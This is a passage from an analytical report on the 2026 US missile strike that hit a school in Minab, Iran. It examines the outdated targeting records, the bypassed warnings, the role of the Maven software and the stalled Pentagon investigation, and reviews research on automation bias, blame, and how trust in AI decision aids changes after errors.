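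The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, put the strike between 10:30 and 11:30. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) quotes the mission's finding that two munitions hit the school a short time apart. The first struck the lower floor and the second the upper floor, where children had moved. The Associated Press could not verify the number.

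Iranian officials and state media have given death tolls from about 150 to at least 175, most often 168. Some reports treat 168 as the total, but Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* attributes to Iranian state media a count of 168 children and 14 adults. The monitoring group Airwars identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. The UN mission counted at least 156. Airwars' figures are probably the best available because the group worked person by person, and they are inconsistent with a count of 168 dead children.

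The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is strong. A video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next door, and no other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks. The UN experts also concluded that the school itself was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. If they are right, the missiles hit where they were aimed, and the mistake was in choosing the target.

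### How the school stayed on the target list

Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that by 2016 a fence separated the school building from the base it had once belonged to. They also show that watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a painted sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. But people briefed on the early findings told the newspaper that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the military develop targets, still labeled the building a military target in the data it passed to Central Command. Officers there used the data to produce the strike coordinates.

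At least one analyst had noticed the changes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), the analyst logged remarks about them in 2019, in a system not connected to the main US targeting database. A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years before the strike. The note's wording matters because a remark about a new wall would have called for another look, but the word "school" should have been enough to take the building off the list.

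The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its data by hand, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. MIDB's replacement is years behind schedule. People reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

The imagery used for the target was reportedly seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the fence had gone up, and a 2018 satellite picture had shown a soccer pitch and play markings. The reviewers' own pictures may therefore have already shown a school. In that case, the age of the imagery was a smaller problem than people accepting the label without checking it against the picture.

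Intelligence officers are supposed to update old DIA data with newer imagery. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said messages had told senior officers that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

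This is the most damaging claim against the commanders, because it means they knew of the risk. But the warnings seem to have been about old intelligence on Iran in general. The same alert on hundreds of entries doesn't show an officer which one is a school, but it is a reason to recheck them all, starting with buildings where civilians might be.

The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is still unclear whether the review included formal vetting of the Minab target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting targets for the first day of a campaign.

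No civilian-harm specialist looked at the site either, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory. After the staff cuts, planners left out the remaining specialists. Wes Bryant, formerly of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that cuts there had also stopped updates to no-strike lists that staff already knew were out of date. The specialists might have missed the school too, but part of their job was to suggest less dangerous ways to carry out a strike. Even if the building had stayed mislabeled, it would probably have been empty during a night strike.

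Accounts also differ on what the military thought it was hitting. One source told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the building was listed as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot nearby. Other reports describe a Guard naval facility. Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the UN experts, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. An old record and a false tip about a commander are different mistakes, and comparing satellite images could expose only the first, by showing that a building had become a school.

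### What Maven did

Staff put the Minab site, still labeled as a Guard facility, into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets, and it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day, the Los Angeles Times' sources said. Maven therefore does not appear to have discovered the target. Preparing such lists, including judging how each target fits the operation's objectives, had taken staffs hours in earlier conflicts, but much of that work now took several minutes.

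Maven therefore processed the target and probably helped select it from a longer list. The officials did not say how Maven ranked the school, which part of the software produced the recommendation, or whether Claude was involved. Livingstone writes that Claude ranked targets inside Maven and drafted legal justifications for strikes, while The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets. Neither described what Claude did, if anything, in the case of the school. Planners wanted to cripple the Guard's navy quickly, so a building labeled as one of its facilities was an obvious choice, and the recommendation does not indicate a malfunction.

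The officials said some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven. These staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir told the newspaper that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If staff took the lack of a warning from Maven to mean that the data was sound, they made an error of omission, a type of error the West Point experiment did not test.

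The claim about overreliance is hard to reconcile with CNN's report of ignored warnings. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. Officers who dismissed them were overruling software, which is nearly the opposite of trusting it too much. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in an older system and never reached the people working in Maven. Records of what each officer saw on screen would show whether that happened, but the Pentagon has not released any.

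### The unpublished investigation

Within a week of the strike, two US officials told Reuters that American forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). But President Trump said on March 7 that Iran had done it. On March 13 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation by a general from outside Central Command and said, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it" (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*).

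In April the general submitted findings to Central Command, which had ordered the investigation and whose own officers had produced the coordinates. A US official told CNN that the command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In September officials involved in the investigation said the report had been nearly complete for several months. CNN's sources also said that Central Command had restricted access to interviews with those involved in the strike, so officers still planning attacks on Iran couldn't learn from them.

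DIA analysts usually review all the relevant imagery and intelligence after a notable strike, but as of early July nobody had ordered this review for Minab. CNN's sources suspected that leaders feared embarrassment, since a DIA review in 2025 had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the agency's director had lost his job. But a US official said the Minab inquiry had to be independent of every agency with a role in the strike. Independence is a fair reason to keep DIA from leading the inquiry, since its own data was in question, but a weaker reason to keep the findings from Congress. In July about two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account, and Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, also said he expected a full report.

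The UN mission's report, published on September 17, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence, because US forces knew of a substantial risk that they would hit a civilian building. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) disputes the legal reasoning too, although its author has no doubt that both the United States and Iran committed war crimes in the conflict. The mission's evidence is weakest on what commanders knew, because the United States did not answer its requests for information. The reported warnings about old intelligence would help fill that gap if someone produced them.

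As of early December 2026, the Pentagon appears to have published no findings, announced no disciplinary action and not said officially whether AI contributed to the error. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a Russian state media report based on Iranian state television, says that Iran has begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries. The US suits may meet the same obstacle as the airliner families' claims in *Koohi*.

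### Who gets the blame

Critics at first suspected that AI was to blame for the strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, links this suspicion to reports that the military had used Claude in the capture of Maduro and to Anthropic's public quarrel with the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* notes that visible damage to civilian sites led critics to blame overreliance on AI, though damage alone can't show what caused a targeting error. In the banking experiments, people who didn't know which team member had erred tended to blame the human. The early reaction to Minab was the opposite, but it came from critics of military AI, not a sample of the public.

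Forty-six Democratic senators wrote to the Pentagon in early March, and more than 120 House Democrats followed on March 12. The House members asked whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. Their questions left out what now seems the most likely explanation, that people supplied the false label, Maven processed it and nobody checked it properly.

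By the time of the House letter, officials had told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A week later, Albergotti reported in Semafor that humans were at fault. His sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, and much of their account described how targeting normally works. The sources had good reason to doubt that AI had invented the target. The later reports about Maven don't contradict that, because they concern how people relied on the software after the false label was in it.

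Lyngaas reported that Hegseth told a Senate committee in the spring that "we follow the law and humans make decisions". He was describing military AI in general, so the statement does not answer the House members' questions. Karen Gibson, a retired general who once directed intelligence at Central Command, said that responsibility would ultimately fall on a commander, not a machine or a software engineer. No commander has publicly accepted responsibility for the Minab strike, whereas McKenzie did so for the Kabul strike within weeks.

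Other critics blame the targeting process. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, and called for both reform and accountability. Officials in the Pentagon's investigation likewise described many small failures rather than one catastrophic decision.

| Explanation | Who could escape blame | What should follow if it is right |
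|---|---|---|
| AI chose the school | Analysts who left the old label in place | Limits on AI in targeting, and scrutiny of its suppliers |
| Humans made the error, not AI | Suppliers, and leaders who encouraged reliance on Maven | Better records and more careful analysts |
| Humans make the decisions | Suppliers, and officials who set the pace | Disclosure of who approved the strike and on what evidence |
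| Commanders bypassed warnings | Analysts and suppliers | Discipline, and a rule against striking on unverified old data |
| The process failed | Individuals, if everyone's share seems small | More reviewers, connected databases and more time |

The evidence so far best fits a failure of process, but that explanation can make it seem that nobody caused the strike. Some of the major decisions that contributed to it can be traced to the people who made them. Hegseth cut the civilian-harm staff, the administration demanded an overwhelming first day, and senior commanders reportedly chose not to recheck old intelligence. An investigator can ask what the people behind each decision knew and what alternatives they had. An analyst who missed a note in a system with no link to the target database had far less chance to prevent the strike.

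A few people have blamed the school's location. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge of the strike, told Livingstone that the main problem was how close the base was. An Iranian American journalist told Fox News that the school served the children of Guard personnel and accused the Guard of using civilians as shields. Some pupils came from Guard families, and others were local children from the Baluch minority. Being near a base can explain deaths from a missile that misses or from a large blast, but not why someone aimed at the school. The UN experts found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

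### What a cross-check could have caught

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human reviewers can. A cross-check could have compared the building's label with satellite images from different years, public listings, and notes in other intelligence systems.

The images would have shown the fence and the new entrances. These alone don't prove that a building is a school, since bases get new walls too, but the play markings should have raised serious doubt. Public information was more explicit. The school had its own website and social media accounts, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Software would still have had to match the name to the right building, and the school was less than 100 yards from the naval base, so a slightly misplaced map pin could have landed on military ground. An enemy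 could also post false listings to protect real bases. Software that finds a match should therefore send the target to an analyst rather than remove it from the list automatically.

This might not take long. If the software flagged one in ten of the 1,000 targets for the first day, and each flag took an analyst an hour to resolve, nine analysts could finish in one 12-hour shift. The real rate could be much higher in a database full of old entries, and then the planners would need more analysts or a shorter target list.

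Nobody has published a test of whether AI would have recognized the school from the Minab file as it stood before the strike. The signs of a school are easy to find once everyone knows that the building was one. A fair test would mix files like Minab's with files on hundreds of real military sites and count both the schools the software found and its false alarms. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that looks for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with it told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for what it missed.

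The case is a clearer argument for better data than for more AI. If the 2019 note had reached the target database, an analyst could have corrected the entry without AI. AI could still help find similar conflicts among thousands of old records, which no staff could reread by hand before a war. But if commanders did bypass the existing alerts, they could bypass a new one just as easily. A cross-check would protect a school only if a flagged target stayed off the strike list until someone had resolved the flag.

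Approval would then be slower only for the doubtful targets. It would also require more than a click, which partly addresses the concern about human approval that witnesses raised in Congress on September 16. The military would need experienced people to do this work, and they may be scarce. Shanahan, Maven's first head, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, but also that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

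## How blame and failure change later reliance

The Minab school strike gives commanders evidence about how far to rely on AI assessments and reminds them that whoever approves a target may have to answer for it. Both are reasons to treat the next assessment differently, but they can lead to different decisions, because the choice that draws the least blame is not always the one most likely to be right.

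### A threshold based on blame

Suppose an AI finding is right with probability *p*. A commander who follows it when it is wrong receives blame *F*, and one who overrides it when it is right receives blame *O*. Nobody blames the commander if the decision turns out well. The expected blame is then (1 − *p*) × *F* for following the finding and *p* × *O* for overriding it. A commander who cares only about avoiding blame will follow the finding when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *O*).

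| Blame for following a wrong finding (*F*) | Blame for overriding a right one (*O*) | Follow if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 25% |

A commander who expects the blame in the top row rejects a finding that is 70 percent likely to be right, while one who expects the blame in the bottom row accepts a finding that is only 30 percent likely to be right. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured how much blame commanders expect in either case.

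A high threshold can be sensible. If striking the wrong building does three times as much harm as sparing a real headquarters, a commander who cares only about harm will also demand 75 percent confidence before striking. The decision becomes defensive when blame is out of proportion to harm and commanders therefore protect themselves by choosing an option they think is worse.

The balance also changes with the situation. A wrong strike in a city could end a commander's career. But if software warns that a truck bomb is approaching a base and the commander ignores it, the commander's own soldiers may die, and investigators will ask about the warning. The team that struck the car in Kabul in 2021 was afraid of missing a second bomber, and the military disciplined nobody for the mistake.

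Blame also depends on whether anyone discovers the error. When a commander rejects a correct finding, no strike takes place and usually nobody learns that the finding was right. If someone finds out only one time in five, the expected value of *O* in the top row falls from 1 to 0.2, and the threshold rises from 75 to 94 percent.

### Evidence on defensive decisions

The best evidence that professionals decide defensively comes from medicine. Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, and reported in 2005 that 93 percent practiced defensive medicine, most often by ordering tests or referrals that patients didn't need. The doctors reported their own behavior during a local insurance crisis, so the percentage may be lower in other places and times.

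Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested how AI changes the blame a doctor can expect. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, more than 1,300 American adults acted as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. Some read that the radiologist had worked without AI, others that an AI had also missed the problem, and others that an AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed.

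| Share of mock jurors who sided with the patient | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist's risk clearly increased after disagreeing with a correct AI. Agreeing with a wrong AI gave little protection, since the differences from the version without AI were not statistically significant.

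These shares can stand in for *F* and *O*. In the brain-bleed case, *F* is 50 and *O* is 73, which gives a threshold of 41 percent. The threshold in the cancer case is 45 percent. Radiologists who cared only about winning in court would therefore follow an AI that was slightly more likely to be wrong than right. This goes somewhat beyond what the experiment tested, because every version involved a missed disease. None of the radiologists acted on a false alarm and harmed a healthy patient, which would be closer to striking a school.

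Telling the jurors how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient toward the radiologist who had disagreed with it, at least in the brain-bleed case. A published error rate could likewise help an officer defend a decision to override a targeting system, since the officer would otherwise have only personal judgment to set against the software's output.

Blame also depends on what counts as normal practice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 mock jurors a case in which a doctor's treatment had harmed the patient. Doctors who accepted an AI's advice to give the standard treatment reduced their risk of liability. When the AI had recommended an unusual treatment, doctors who rejected the advice and gave the standard one were not similarly protected. If military investigators think the same way, officers will be safest from blame when the software recommends standard procedure,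 and more exposed when it recommends something else, even if they follow standard procedure.

Expecting to answer for a decision can also make people more careful. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer automation-bias errors on a simulated flight task. When the same research group studied professional pilots, telling them they were accountable had no clear effect, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This suggests that officers' own sense of responsibility for accuracy will prevent more errors than a reminder that someone will be blamed.

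### After people see an AI make a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, is the source of the idea that people abandon an algorithm once they have seen it err. In five experiments, people made forecasts, such as how well business students would do in their course. Some first watched a statistical model make forecasts, some watched a human, and others watched both or neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's.

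People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They forgave the human more readily for similar mistakes. But they had to rely entirely on either the model or the human, whereas commanders can accept one finding and reject the next. The forecasts were also of a kind that nobody could get exactly right, so anyone who watched the model was bound to see it miss.

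Later studies narrowed the claim. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people who had seen no errors often gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. But in one experiment, national security professionals gave the algorithm less weight than members of the public did, and their accuracy suffered. Dietvorst and colleagues themselves found in 2018 that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

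Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found that people lost more trust in an automated aid when it failed on items they found easy. An analyst may therefore lose more trust in a detection model after seeing it wrongly flag a cloud than after learning that it confused two types of truck, although a reviewer is more likely to miss the truck error.

Some people go on relying on a machine after watching it fail. Robinette and colleagues (2016) had 26 volunteers follow a robot to a meeting room, and for half of them the robot navigated badly. When smoke filled the corridor and an alarm went off a few minutes later, all 26 followed the robot, although they could have left the way they had come in. An emergency gives people little time to think of an alternative, and the same may be true in a headquarters under missile attack.

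### How much one error should count

A system's record of results gives a standard for judging these reactions. Suppose a system has been right in 95 findings and wrong in 5. One more error lowers its estimated accuracy from 95 percent to about 94 percent (95 out of 101). A commander who requires at least 75 percent accuracy would need to see 27 errors in a row before rejecting the system's findings. If the record is relevant to current conditions, someone who switches the system off after one mistake is overreacting.

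An AI system's past record is often weak evidence about the model now in use. If the contractor replaced the model last week, 100 earlier findings are mostly evidence about different software. If the new model has four successes and no errors, its first mistake lowers its success rate from 100 to 80 percent.

An error can also point to a cause that affects some findings much more than others. If 11 of the 101 findings relied on old database records and all six errors were among them, the system would be right in 5 of those 11 findings (45 percent) and in all 90 of the others. The overall figure of 94 percent would be far too high for the first group and slightly too low for the second. The commander should stop accepting findings based on old records until someone has checked them, but can keep using the rest. This kind of response was needed after Minab, since the same flaw could affect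 any target with an outdated entry.

### Blaming the wrong adviser

To respond in this way, a commander has to know which part of the system failed. That is difficult when several tools contribute and the results arrive late. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this problem with a naval battle game. Players divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. Once a minute for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send on defense, and another recommended how many to send on the attack. Players had 30 seconds to decide while the battle continued.

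Both advisers gave imperfect advice. The defense adviser sent aircraft at once and in a group, but players scored best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time. The attack adviser recommended attacking early, and the timing of attacks affected the score less.

After a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, while many left their defense unchanged. After a good game, they were more likely to keep attacking early. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed one of the two advisers for their losses and corrected the less important mistake.

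The claim that players blamed the attack adviser is an inference from how they played. The researchers collected ratings of trust in each adviser but did not analyze them for this study. Parakh and Feigh also consider that players may have held aircraft back simply because they felt short of defenders. The analysis covered 26 people aged 18 to 39, all of whom played video games, and it identified the best strategy from their scores instead of proving it. The more modest finding that losing players change something conspicuous without fixing the cause seems well supported for this game. If the cause at Minab was an old record, a staff that reacted by retraining the detection model would be making a similar mistake.

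### When the AI catches a human error

A group at Colorado State University ran two studies on how trust changes when an AI catches a human expert's mistake. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people play students planning their courses with an adviser. In half the versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course. The adviser then found the error in a rule book, the adviser asked an AI to check, or the AI flagged the error automatically. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

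Participants trusted the adviser less after an error and were less willing to consult the adviser again, even though the error had been corrected. They did not trust the AI more for catching the error.

In the second study, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a video of a technician scanning a patient's leg for a blood clot, and pooled the results with those of the first study. The technician's errors again reduced trust in the technician but did not significantly affect trust in the AI. People rated the technician as more expert when an AI monitored the scan automatically (5.7 on a seven-point scale) than when there was no AI (4.6). When the technician had to ask the AI for help, the rating was 5.0, not clearly different from the rating without AI. The course-planning study found no such pattern.

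A commander depends on an intelligence officer in a similar way, because the commander usually can't check the officer's work. If these results carry over, when the software catches an officer's outdated record, the commander will trust the officer less and the software no more than before. Officers might then not want their work checked. The medical result suggests they would be less embarrassed by a check run on everyone's targets than by one they have to request.

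The AI in these studies was always right, so they provide no evidence about trust after an AI error. Prahl and Van Swol (2017) tested this in a forecasting task and found that people discounted an adviser's later forecasts more after bad advice from a computer than after the same bad advice from a person.

### Complacency after long success

A long run without errors can make people complacent about monitoring automation. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers on a flight simulator steered, managed fuel and monitored automation that handled engine faults. They noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. When monitoring was their only task, constant reliability did not cause this difficulty. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts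 as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice did not cure it.

Better software makes errors rarer, so reviewers get less practice at finding them. An analyst who reviews 20 findings a day encounters an average of two errors a day if the system is 90 percent accurate, but only one every five days if it is 99 percent accurate.

A better system can still let fewer errors through, even if it makes reviewers complacent. Suppose a system that is 90 percent accurate makes 100 errors in 1,000 findings, and alert reviewers catch 80 of them, so 20 get through. If accuracy rises to 99 percent and the reviewers relax until they catch only a third of the errors, about 7 of the 10 errors get through. But if conditions then change, as in unfamiliar terrain, and accuracy drops back to 90 percent without the reviewers noticing, about 67 errors get through, more than three times as many as at the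 start.

Training can reduce this risk. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students on a simulated life-support system with an automated diagnostic aid. Some students experienced failures of the aid, while others only heard that failures could happen. Those who had experienced failures checked the aid more thoroughly afterward, although some students in both groups still accepted a wrong diagnosis. An equivalent for a targeting staff would be to slip known false targets into exercises, and perhaps into the daily workload with safeguards to keep them off the strike list.

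### Repairing trust

Explaining why a system made an error can restore users' trust after a failure, even when that trust is unwarranted. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs using an automated detector. Students who saw the detector make obvious mistakes distrusted it. When the researchers explained why it might err, trust and reliance increased, even when they were not warranted.

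Attempts to repair trust may also only partly succeed. In a 2025 study by Han and Ko, cited in a review by Kim and colleagues, trust dropped sharply after a conspicuous error and later corrections partly restored it. Esterwood and Robert (2023) had 400 people work online with a robot that made three mistakes. By the end, apologies, denials, explanations and promises had all failed to fully restore how trustworthy people thought it was.

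Restored trust is useful to a commander only if the system has improved, and a fresh test can provide evidence that it has. If a retrained model gets 59 independent test cases right in a row, testers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 5 percent in those conditions. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, they would need 299. Such testing is a small burden compared with the harm of a wrong strike, but testers would have to choose cases that resemble the original failure, because passing 299 tests on tanks in the desert would not show whether the model can recognize a school.

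### What commanders never find out

All these adjustments depend on learning which findings were right. Suppose 90 of a system's 100 recommendations are right. The commander accepts 60, and 57 of those turn out to be right.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Rejected | 33 | 7 | 40 |
| All | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The commander's record shows 57 successes in 60 decisions, or 95 percent, but leaves out the 33 correct findings that the commander rejected. The commander rejected 40 findings in all, and rejecting that many at random would have discarded about 36 correct ones, so the commander did only slightly better than chance. But because 95 percent is better than the system's own 90 percent, the commander may feel that the rejections were good judgment. Some of them may have been right for other reasons, such as the risk to nearby civilians, but the record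 can't show that either.

Distrust can therefore last much longer than it should. An officer who stops accepting a system's findings after an error no longer sees how they turn out, so he or she can't discover that the system has improved. Denrell and March (2001) called this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. A staff could correct for it by following up a random sample of rejected findings. In this example, checking ten of the 40 would turn up about eight that were right.

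Accepted findings also need checking, because a destroyed building looks much the same whether or not it was a headquarters. If the command discovers only one of the three wrong strikes, it will record 59 successes in 60, or 98 percent.

Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, considers this the biggest risk of military AI. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes him as saying that a military that doesn't assess the effects of its operations can't tell whether its tools "are making things better or worse." Lewis adds that armed forces rarely ask for AI features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

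Cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm program make this information scarcer. Zhang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that the remaining staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence were not allowed to investigate Minab or other major incidents. When Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command, which runs the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific, the command replied that it had no infrastructure to handle such reports.

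According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which cites Bloomberg, some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the Minab strike. But Central Command reportedly limited access to the interviews, which would have kept the lessons from officers planning later strikes.

Developers may not hear about failures. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials in charge of ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Officials for three of the projects did not know whether anyone would monitor them continuously once they were in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey covered only ten of the more than 300 projects in progress, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The Pentagon division that teaches its guidelines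 for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts.

Commanders get plenty of feedback about the pace of strikes, but a count of targets struck doesn't show whether the strikes achieved anything. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, Admiral Cooper had reportedly told Washington that US forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets in Iran, yet the war continued.

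### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Organizations can respond to a failure very differently from individuals. One example is the US Army's reaction when the automation in its Patriot missile system killed friendly troops. Patriot is an automated air defense, a type of system Summers calls the closest precedent for AI in targeting. Its software classifies objects on radar by features such as speed and flight path, and can recommend an engagement to the crew or, in automatic mode, fire by itself.

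On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the battery had received no reply when it queried the aircraft's identity. A British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had focused on recognizing threats in general and had not prepared them well for false alarms. The battery was working without its full communications equipment, so it had little outside information to check the classification against.

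Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) recounts that Patriot units first responded with a partial restriction, keeping their launchers on standby but leaving the software in automatic mode. On April 2 a false ballistic missile appeared on a battery's screens, and an order came to make the launchers ready. The people who made them ready did not expect this to launch anything, but the software was still in automatic mode and fired. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

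In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles as confirmed or probable successes. The other two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. The board wrote that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended new software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control, as well as better ways of identifying friendly aircraft.

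The Army kept Patriot, upgraded it and still uses it. That was defensible, since the alternative was to face ballistic missiles without it, and the errors were mainly in identifying aircraft. But crew training improved more slowly than the equipment. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, was still arguing in 2017 that crews needed much deeper training to supervise the automation. An army can buy new software in one contract, but its operators need years to build expertise, which it loses whenever experienced operators move on.

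The F/A-18 case applies less directly to decision support because Patriot in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon. The Tornado case is closer because the crew that shot it down decided to fire, much as a commander decides whether to act on an AI finding.

### The Pentagon's use of AI after Minab

After Minab, the Pentagon used AI more in targeting, and the failure became an argument for using it more still. In March 2026, when the investigation was just beginning, the department ordered Maven to become a program of record. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a July commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, puts the number of US strikes in Iran at 13,500 and says Maven supported almost all of them. Harper reported that the number of Maven users doubled between January and September.

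The department also made Maven harder to do without. Maven has replaced several older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*), so an officer who loses trust in it has fewer other systems to check it against. The only major AI product the Pentagon has dropped is Anthropic's Claude, and the reason was a dispute over how the military could use it, not any finding about its accuracy.

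By September, Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office had made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Central Command also brought in more public information about civilian activity and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that officials refilled a handful of the civilian-protection posts they had cut at Central Command.

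Greater use of AI is easier to justify if people caused the failure. As Albergotti noted, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the Minab label unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. Software can make that comparison for thousands of sites. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope AI and better-connected databases will reduce errors, and that the Pentagon announced an initiative on AI agents soon after the failures became public.

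The new checks address what went wrong, but Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so an old label may stay there even after the software flags it. Some officials and outside experts told Bloomberg they feared a repeat.

Whether the checks reduce errors depends partly on how analysts react to them. Suppose that 1,000 targets include ten mislabeled civilian buildings, and that analysts working alone would catch five. If the software catches eight and the analysts stop looking, two buildings stay on the list instead of five. If the software catches only four and the analysts stop looking, six stay. If they keep looking and catch half of what it misses, three stay. Some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence before it could do so. Now that it can, they have more reason to treat the lack of a flag as a sign that a target is safe to strike.

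None of this shows how individual officers changed. The number of users measures access to Maven, and people can log in every day while rejecting much of what it recommends. Better measures would be how often analysts accepted Maven's findings before and after February 28 and how long they spent on each, but the Pentagon has published neither.

The department's plans now go beyond decision support. In September Hegseth announced a command for autonomous warfare, and a December 3 memo set a deadline of next October to establish it, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Support in Congress is uncertain. The plan suggests that the Minab strike did little to weaken the leadership's confidence in military AI, though it is not a response to the strike.

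Foreign Policy In Focus asks why a system designed to speed up strikes has no equally clear public requirement to slow down after grave civilian harm. A complete halt would be hard to accept during a war, particularly for commanders whose troops were under missile attack, but a narrower rule would be easier to defend. After a strike like the one on Minab, the command could suspend strikes on all planned targets that relied on equally old records until an analyst had checked each target, and continue with the rest.
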